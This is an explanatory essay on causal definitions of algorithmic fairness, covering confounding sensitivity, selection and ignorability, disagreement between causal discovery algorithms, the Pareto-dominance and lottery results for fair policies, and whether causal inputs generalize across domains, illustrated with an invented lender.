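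Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, offer a way to estimate how much damage a hidden cause could do. One of their examples predicts law students' first-year grades from their college grades and admission test scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Assume there are no hidden causes, and build a counterfactually fair model from the parts of the grades and scores that the graph leaves unexplained.
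2. Now assume that a hidden cause makes those unexplained parts correlated by some amount p, and fit the causal model again.
3. Use the new causal model to work out what each student's grades and scores would have been if her race had been different, and measure how much the prediction changes.
4. Repeat this for other values of p, and ask experts which values are plausible.

In the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, rose only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, then rose noticeably again. The researchers suspect that a small misfit in the model caused the first jump and that numerical instability caused the last. They report that their model was less unfair at every value of p than ordinary models trained with or without race. They found the same when they used a 2014 survey to predict the health of staff in Britain's National Health Service.

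However, Kilbertus and colleagues scored their own model and the ordinary models on different measures, so the scores aren't directly comparable. They scored their own model by how much its predictions changed with a student's race, but the ordinary models by how far their predictions were from the fair model's. An ordinary model can be far from the fair one simply because it uses more information.

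The experiments also let hidden causes link grades with test scores, but not race with either, so they would miss a case like the third row of the table. Since p can't be determined from the data, the result depends on an expert's guess about how strong an unrecorded cause could be. Relying on that guess is still better than tacitly assuming that p is zero.

### Who is missing from the records?

Many causal fairness models assume ignorability. For the lender, this means that if its group B borrowers had belonged to group A, they would have looked, as a group, like its actual group A borrowers. A randomised trial justifies this kind of assumption because chance decides who gets the treatment. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* argues that ignorability is unlikely to hold when people had to pass through a filter to get into the data.

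For example, most men who went to college in the 1950s would almost certainly not have gone if they had been born female, so there would be no grades to compare. Another example is a law school applicant whose disability halves the hours she can study. She is probably exceptional to have got so far, and would have done extremely well without the disability. The usual model instead assumes that without it she would have been an average applicant.

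For the census income data, the paper shows that the assumption must be false for sex. A fixed rule decided who was included, with conditions such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. The argument goes as follows:

1. Women in the general population were only 0.475 times as likely as men to end up in the data.
2. If ignorability held, being born male would multiply every included woman's chance of inclusion by the same factor, 1 ÷ 0.475, or about 2.1.
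3. Any woman who met the conditions was already certain to be included, so as a man her chance would have been 210%, which is impossible.

When ignorability fails, the standard models can no longer be interpreted causally, but they still guarantee that every group gets the same distribution of predictions. A lender could get that guarantee without a causal graph. A census or a random sample of the whole population would avoid the failure of ignorability, but lenders' data depend on who chooses to apply and whom staff then approve.

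The paper's formal argument covers sex at birth but not race. Even in the whole population, a child's race is correlated with the parents' education and wealth and with the neighbourhood. Whether a counterfactual that changes race should change those too depends on the constructivists' question of what race is, so statisticians can't entirely avoid it.

### When algorithms draw different graphs

A lender that doesn't trust its own graph could have software learn one from the data. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied three standard algorithms to the same census data. PC tests which variables are independent, GES searches for the graph that best fits the data, and FCI also allows for hidden common causes. The graphs differed substantially in the number and direction of their arrows, and in how they connected race, sex, age and marital status to salary. FCI left many of the important arrow directions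 undecided.

An auditor could reach different conclusions about the same data by changing the software. *Causal Humility* recommends recording whether each path is visible, absent or unresolved. If an algorithm finds no path from race to salary, the auditor should report that it found no path, not that race has no effect.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang cite research by Rūta Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues which found that even slight errors in a causal graph can significantly change conclusions about fairness. It is also unclear which algorithm to rely on. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) compared PC, GES and SIMY by how realistic the data generated from their graphs was, and the results varied with the dataset. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) uses a graph drawn by experts as a benchmark for heart failure data, which is useful if the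 experts are right.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) reports more hopeful results for methods that don't require the direction of every arrow to be known. In simulations with 10 variables and 20 arrows, average unfairness was 0.264 for a model with every input and 0.203 for one that left out only the protected attribute. The two proposed methods reduced it to about 0.08 using a graph learned from data by GES, and they did about as well with that graph as with the correct partial graph. Results varied widely between simulations, however, and a model that used the true graph had no unfairness.

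### Preparing for the worst plausible graph

Chikahara makes the problem smaller by grouping variables into clusters. A bank, for example, might put its employment columns in one cluster and its housing columns in another. An algorithm then learns the arrows between clusters without having to work out those inside each one. This takes far fewer statistical tests, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate.

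Some arrows between clusters will still have no known direction. For each plausible way of pointing them, the method works out which clusters to adjust for when estimating the effect of the protected attributes. It then trains a model to keep

prediction error + weight × worst unfairness under any of those adjustments

as low as possible. The user chooses the weight, as in the selector of Belitz and colleagues.

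The method did best in simulations with many variables. With 45 variables and linear relationships, its average unfairness was 0.020, compared with 0.040 and 0.052 for two earlier methods that learn arrows between individual variables, and its prediction error was slightly lower. The table shows results on real data.

| Model | German credit: AUC | German credit: unfairness | Census income: AUC | Census income: unfairness |
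|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 0.762 | 0.173 | 0.874 | 0.030 |
| Protected attributes left out | 0.695 | 0.101 | 0.805 | 0.018 |
| Earlier method with lower unfairness on German credit | 0.756 | 0.082 | 0.812 | 0.015 |
| Chikahara's cluster method | 0.760 | 0.065 | 0.829 | 0.014 |
| Only inputs that the protected attributes don't affect | 0.582 | 0 | 0.709 | 0 |

On the German data, the cluster method removed more than half of the unfairness with almost no loss of accuracy. On the census data, its fairness advantage over the earlier method was much smaller than the variation between runs. Nobody knows the true causal graph for either dataset, so Chikahara measured unfairness using graphs from earlier research. If those graphs are wrong, the fairness scores may be wrong too.

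The method also assumes that no hidden cause affects two of the recorded variables. It can handle a causal link whose direction is unknown, but it has no guarantee if, for example, unrecorded family history affects both race and postcode. Users have to choose clusters with no causal cycles between them, although the method still worked in Chikahara's tests when there were cycles. The model takes race or sex as an input, which would be legally risky for an American lender.

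The invented lender could apply the same caution by hand and keep only inputs that are acceptable under every plausible graph. Only duration and browser type meet that test under all three accounts of the town. The lender loses no information by dropping the instalment, because duration gives the same information, but dropping postcode means ignoring a flood risk that may be real.

Loan duration stays on the list in all three cases only because the lender approved it. The second account, in which monthly budgets determine loan lengths, weakens the lender's reason for approving it.

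## Do causally fair rules lead to good decisions?

Even if the lender's graph is correct and everyone agrees on which causal paths from race to allow, a rule that respects those paths could still make bad decisions. Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler, Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that, for nearly every population, any rule that satisfies one of several popular causal definitions of fairness has an alternative that everyone with a stake in the results would prefer.

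Their example is a college with too few places. Some people on its admissions board care only about how many of the students they admit will graduate. Others also want more students from a racial group that has had fewer educational opportunities. Each of them values an applicant at

chance of graduating if admitted + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to that group, otherwise 0).

They differ only in λ, which is zero or more. One policy Pareto dominates another if nobody on the board likes it less and at least one member likes it more. It strongly dominates the other if every member prefers it.

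The invented lender can face a similar choice. Say it has 1,000 applicants, half from each group, and money for 500 loans.

| Whom the lender approves | Loans to group B | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who wants a short loan | 125 | 466 |
| 500 people drawn by lottery | 250 | 425 |
| Everyone whose browser works properly | 250 | 440 |
| 240 short loans in group A, and 125 short and 135 long loans in group B | 260 | 442 |

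The lottery and the browser rule are both counterfactually fair. The last row is the manager's scheme for equal approval rates, with ten loans moved from group A to group B. It strongly dominates both rules for anyone who wants loans repaid and doesn't object to lending to group B.

### Why a fair policy is nearly always dominated

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants. Race affects their educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation for college and their test scores. Preparation also affects the test score and the chance of graduating, but the admissions board sees only race and the score. The researchers found the best policy under each of five causal definitions of fairness, with λ set to ¼. In every case, another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

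Two of the five definitions are counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. The other three concern what would happen to people if the college admitted them. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires the board to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The proof for this definition goes roughly as follows:

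1. An undominated policy has one cutoff for each group. If the board passed over a stronger applicant for a weaker one from the same group, swapping them would please everybody.
2. Equal admission rates among future graduates tie the two cutoffs together, and the number of places then fixes both. At most one undominated policy is left.
3. That policy must also equalise admission rates among the applicants who would not graduate, but the board has no cutoff left to adjust. If the rates happen to match, a slight change in those applicants' scores will upset them.

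An exception therefore requires a coincidence, like the exact cancellations that violate faithfulness. Similar arguments apply to four of the five definitions. The fifth requires that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted. An undominated policy can sometimes satisfy this definition, but not in the college example.

The theorem proves that a better policy exists, but not that it is much better. In the lender's table, the advantage over the browser rule is two more repaid loans and ten more loans to group B. The theorem doesn't cover the invented town, because it assumes that applicants' value to the board varies continuously. The better policy has to be "feasible", but this means only that it doesn't exceed the number of places. It may well use a different cutoff for each race, even though the US Supreme Court largely ended race-conscious college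 admissions in 2023.

### When fairness requires a lottery

Under counterfactual or path-specific fairness, the best the simulated board could do was give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their test score. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. Find the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission, and call that chance p.
2. Fairness requires p to equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. None of them has a chance above p, so the average can be p only if they all have exactly p.
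3. If she might have had any test score as a member of the other group, this covers everyone in that group.
4. Anyone else in her own group must also have the average chance of people in the other group, which is p.

The third step works only if the effect of race on test scores varies unpredictably from person to person. If belonging to one group lowered everyone's score by the same amount, the board could lower that group's cutoff to match, and changing an applicant's race would never change her result. Kusner and colleagues' car insurer avoids the lottery in the same way, by subtracting a fixed racial preference for red cars. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect uniform effects to be rare, which seems right for test scores.

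The proof also switches the applicant's race along with her score. If the board may consider race directly, the same steps show only that everyone within a racial group has the same chance of admission, and the rates could differ between the two groups. The board can use anything it knows that race does not affect. In the paper's example this is age, which would then decide who gets in, and for the lender it is browser type.

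Permitting a route does not always help. In the college example, the path-specific rule forbids only the direct route from opportunities to the test score and permits the one through preparation. But the board cannot see preparation, only a score that mixes the permitted influence with the forbidden one, so it has to ignore the score. The lender is in a better position because its records include loan duration. If it forbids every route except those through duration, the theorem requires it to treat applicants with the same loan duration and browser alike. Unlike a lottery, this rule still lets the lender distinguish between applicants, and it is close to what the lender wanted to do anyway.

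The lottery theorem doesn't apply to versions of path-specific fairness, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, that don't require fairness for every combination of recorded facts. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that policies under those versions are still typically dominated. The theorem also doesn't apply to justifiable fairness or the definition behind SeqSel, both of which would let a lender decide by duration alone.

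### Should a fair process be judged by its results?

A defender of process fairness can reply that process rules are not meant to maximise anything. The House of Lords gave Charles Ridge a right to be heard without asking whether hearings produce better chief constables. On this view, the last row of the lender's table is no improvement, because it still judges applicants by race.

That defence is reasonable for the duration rule but poor for the lottery. A well-prepared applicant who loses a lottery can complain about the process itself, because the board ignored the evidence of her preparation. Accuracy was one of Leventhal's six rules of fair procedure, and a process that ignores all relevant evidence falls short of it.

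Silva (2024), who helped invent counterfactual fairness, gives a different reply in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a constraint on predictions, which an institution can combine with other considerations when it makes decisions. A bank could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme risks, then rank the remaining applicants by a counterfactually fair score. This works if the fair score still distinguishes between applicants. Under the conditions of the lottery theorem, such a score calculated from race and test results would be the same for everybody, so the bank couldn't use it to rank them.

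Silva also considers a woman whose business is more likely to fail because her neighbours are prejudiced against her ethnic group. Refusing her a loan would make the decision depend on that prejudice, but approving it may leave her in debt. Silva suggests that others should share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks. Changing the inputs to the lending decision cannot spread that cost.

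### When the goal is unfair

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, trace the problem to the decision-maker's objective. For example, an employer may want to hire whoever will satisfy the most customers, measured as quality of work × hours worked. People who take parental leave work fewer hours, so the employer gains by guessing from an application who will take it. Because the leave comes after the application, it can't affect anything the employer sees when hiring. Every hiring policy is therefore counterfactually fair with respect to parental leave, even one that screens out applicants likely to take it.

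Their test begins with a list of "essential" features, which would be legitimate to use even if they were strongly correlated with the protected attribute. A goal is fair if

best expected result using the essential features and the protected attribute = best expected result using the essential features alone.

The employer fails if quality of work is the only essential feature, because knowing about leave would still help. One remedy is to replace hours worked with the difference between a person's hours and the average for people with the same leave status. The employer then gains nothing by guessing who will take leave, so it has no reason to look for proxies.

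Jørgensen and colleagues applied the fairness test to a simulated mathematics department that admits half of 100,000 applicants. The goal of maximising graduates was unfair when the test score was the essential feature, so they corrected it by subtracting 0.07 from the value it assigned to each majority student.

| | Original goal | Corrected goal |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
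| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

This is the same kind of adjustment as λ in the other college example, except that the fairness test sets its size instead of each board member's preferences. Of the 2,057 additional minority students, 394 graduate and 1,663 enrol but don't finish, which is the burden that worries Silva. Of the majority students they displaced, 491 would have graduated, so the department loses 97 graduates overall.

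The size of the correction depends on the list of essential features. If graduation were on the list, the original goal would pass and nobody's place would change. The researchers rejected that option because it would lead a department without applicants' résumé scores to demand higher test scores from the minority. They present the choice of essential features as an ethical judgment, like the choice of resolving variables.

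On the Florida data, with only the degree of the charge listed as essential, the correction lowered Black defendants' average predicted risk from 56% to 44% and left white defendants' at 43%. The average squared error rose from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 for giving everyone the same prediction. The correction could be quite different if prior offences were also listed as essential. A judge who uses the corrected figure should know that it is no longer an estimate of recorded reoffending.

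Another response is to loosen the definition. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference*, reuse the college model and compare each group's graduation rate under a policy with what it would be if the college did not exist. Many undominated policies satisfy their "no-worse-off" measure perfectly, so a board could pick among them. This is possible because the measure depends only on the effects of admission, which also means an applicant cannot use it to object to a particular input.

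### Is counterfactual fairness just equal rates?

A lender could skip the causal graph if a causal definition of fairness amounts to a simple comparison between groups. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that whether a definition does so depends on how race came to be linked with the outcome.

| Source of the link in the data | What counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to |
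|---|---|
| Race affects how the outcome is recorded, as when police pursue one group's crimes more often | Demographic parity: equal rates of positive predictions |
| Race and the outcome affect who is in the data | Equalized odds: equal rates among people with the same outcome |
| Race and the inputs affect who is in the data | Calibration: a given prediction means the same risk in each group |

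In the third case, the most accurate counterfactually fair model is also the most accurate model of any kind for a population without the selection. The same is true in the second case if the outcome is equally common in both populations. Fairness then reduces accuracy only on the biased records. The first case has no such guarantee, because the records don't contain the true outcomes.

These results require the link between race and the outcome to be "purely spurious", meaning that once race is known, only the parts of a record that race does not affect help predict the outcome. The results don't apply to the invented lender, because race affects default through loan duration and postcode.

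Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) make a stronger claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They prove that a counterfactually fair model gives each group the same distribution of predictions, assuming the background factors in the causal model are independent of race. Silva accepts this for the basic definition of counterfactual fairness but not for path-specific versions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for Berkeley. If sex and admission have no hidden common cause, the university's unequal overall admission rates are enough to show that it was not counterfactually fair, even though the gap disappears within departments.

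The dispute is about the reverse claim, that equal rates imply counterfactual fairness. The manager's original scheme is a counterexample because it has equal rates but is not counterfactually fair. A group B applicant who wants a short loan is certain to get it, but she would have had only a two-thirds chance if she had been in group A, assuming she would still have wanted a short loan.

Rosenblatt and Witter get around such cases by choosing the causal model themselves. They take any predictive model with equal rates, declare its prediction to be the person's background factor, and note that changing the person's race does not change that factor. Silva objects that calling the prediction a background factor does not make it a cause. Suppose a college ranks applicants within their own racial group. Someone in the top tenth of group A might also have ranked in the top tenth if they had been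 in group B, or might have been average there. The records fit both possibilities, but the ranking is counterfactually fair only in the first.

Silva is right about the definition, but the trick is still a useful warning. A company with equal approval rates could invent a causal model under which its decisions count as counterfactually fair, so a regulator should ask for evidence for the causal model.

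Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods for equalising rates beat three existing counterfactual methods on accuracy, fairness and speed. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because one of the three was meant to use only inputs that race does not affect, but they gave it every input except the protected attributes. They argued that unaffected inputs hardly ever exist.

### Do causal inputs predict more reliably?

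Causal inputs may still have a practical advantage. The argument is that an input that causes default should keep predicting it when the lender opens in another town, while an input that is only correlated with default may not. A lender would then have a business reason to prefer causal inputs, whatever its view of fairness.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks, including income, unemployment, diabetes and voting. For each task, they used existing research to sort inputs into those that almost certainly cause the outcome, a wider group that arguably do, and the rest. They then trained models in some settings and tested them in others.

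In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were the most accurate in the new setting, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models that used only clear causes did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. When the setting changed, causal models usually lost at least as much accuracy as the others. In all five tasks where the researchers could identify effects of the outcome, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new setting. For diabetes, these effects included high blood pressure and heart disease.

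To check whether they had chosen the wrong causes, the researchers removed causal inputs one at a time and tried 500 random sets of inputs per task. Almost none of these selections did better than using all the inputs. The main exception was a task about whether students answer questions correctly, where models did better without the skill being tested as an input, even though it is plainly a cause. Software was no better at finding causes. The PC algorithm returned any in only 4 of 14 tasks, and for unemployment it picked the number of weeks a person had worked that year.

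Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks. Many of the supposed causes, such as race and place of birth in the income data, were related to the outcome in ways that changed a great deal between settings, while many of the other inputs had stable relationships with it. They conclude that the theory's assumptions did not hold, because the causes were mislabelled or hidden causes were interfering. Nastl and Hardt agree that their own results don't contradict the theory. But a lender would have to choose its causes in much the same way, from published research and its own judgment, and could easily make the same mistakes.

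Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal model performed better. They reversed the effect of the "non-causal" inputs between training and testing, and a model that relied on those inputs did badly. However, their formula generates the outcome from both kinds of input in the same way. The simulation therefore shows the value of using inputs whose effects are stable, whether or not they are labeled causal.

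A lender that opens in a new town will soon have a few repayment records from there. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out when causal knowledge helps in this position. The lender uses its many old records to train several candidate models, each on a set of inputs that might be stable, and uses the new records to choose between them. For linear models, it can reliably benefit from the best candidate only if the others' average squared error in the new town is higher by more than roughly

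log(number of candidates) ÷ number of new records.

Below that, no method can reliably tell which candidate is best. Large changes between towns tend to create large differences in error, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions have changed a lot. The lender also needs enough old records to train the candidates well.

Even in the invented town, a feature that causes missed payments can be a less stable predictor than one that doesn't. The effect of browser type would vanish as soon as someone fixed the payment page, while surname initials could help predict default for decades without causing it. A lender that wants a reliable model can compare its inputs across several towns or years without a causal graph.
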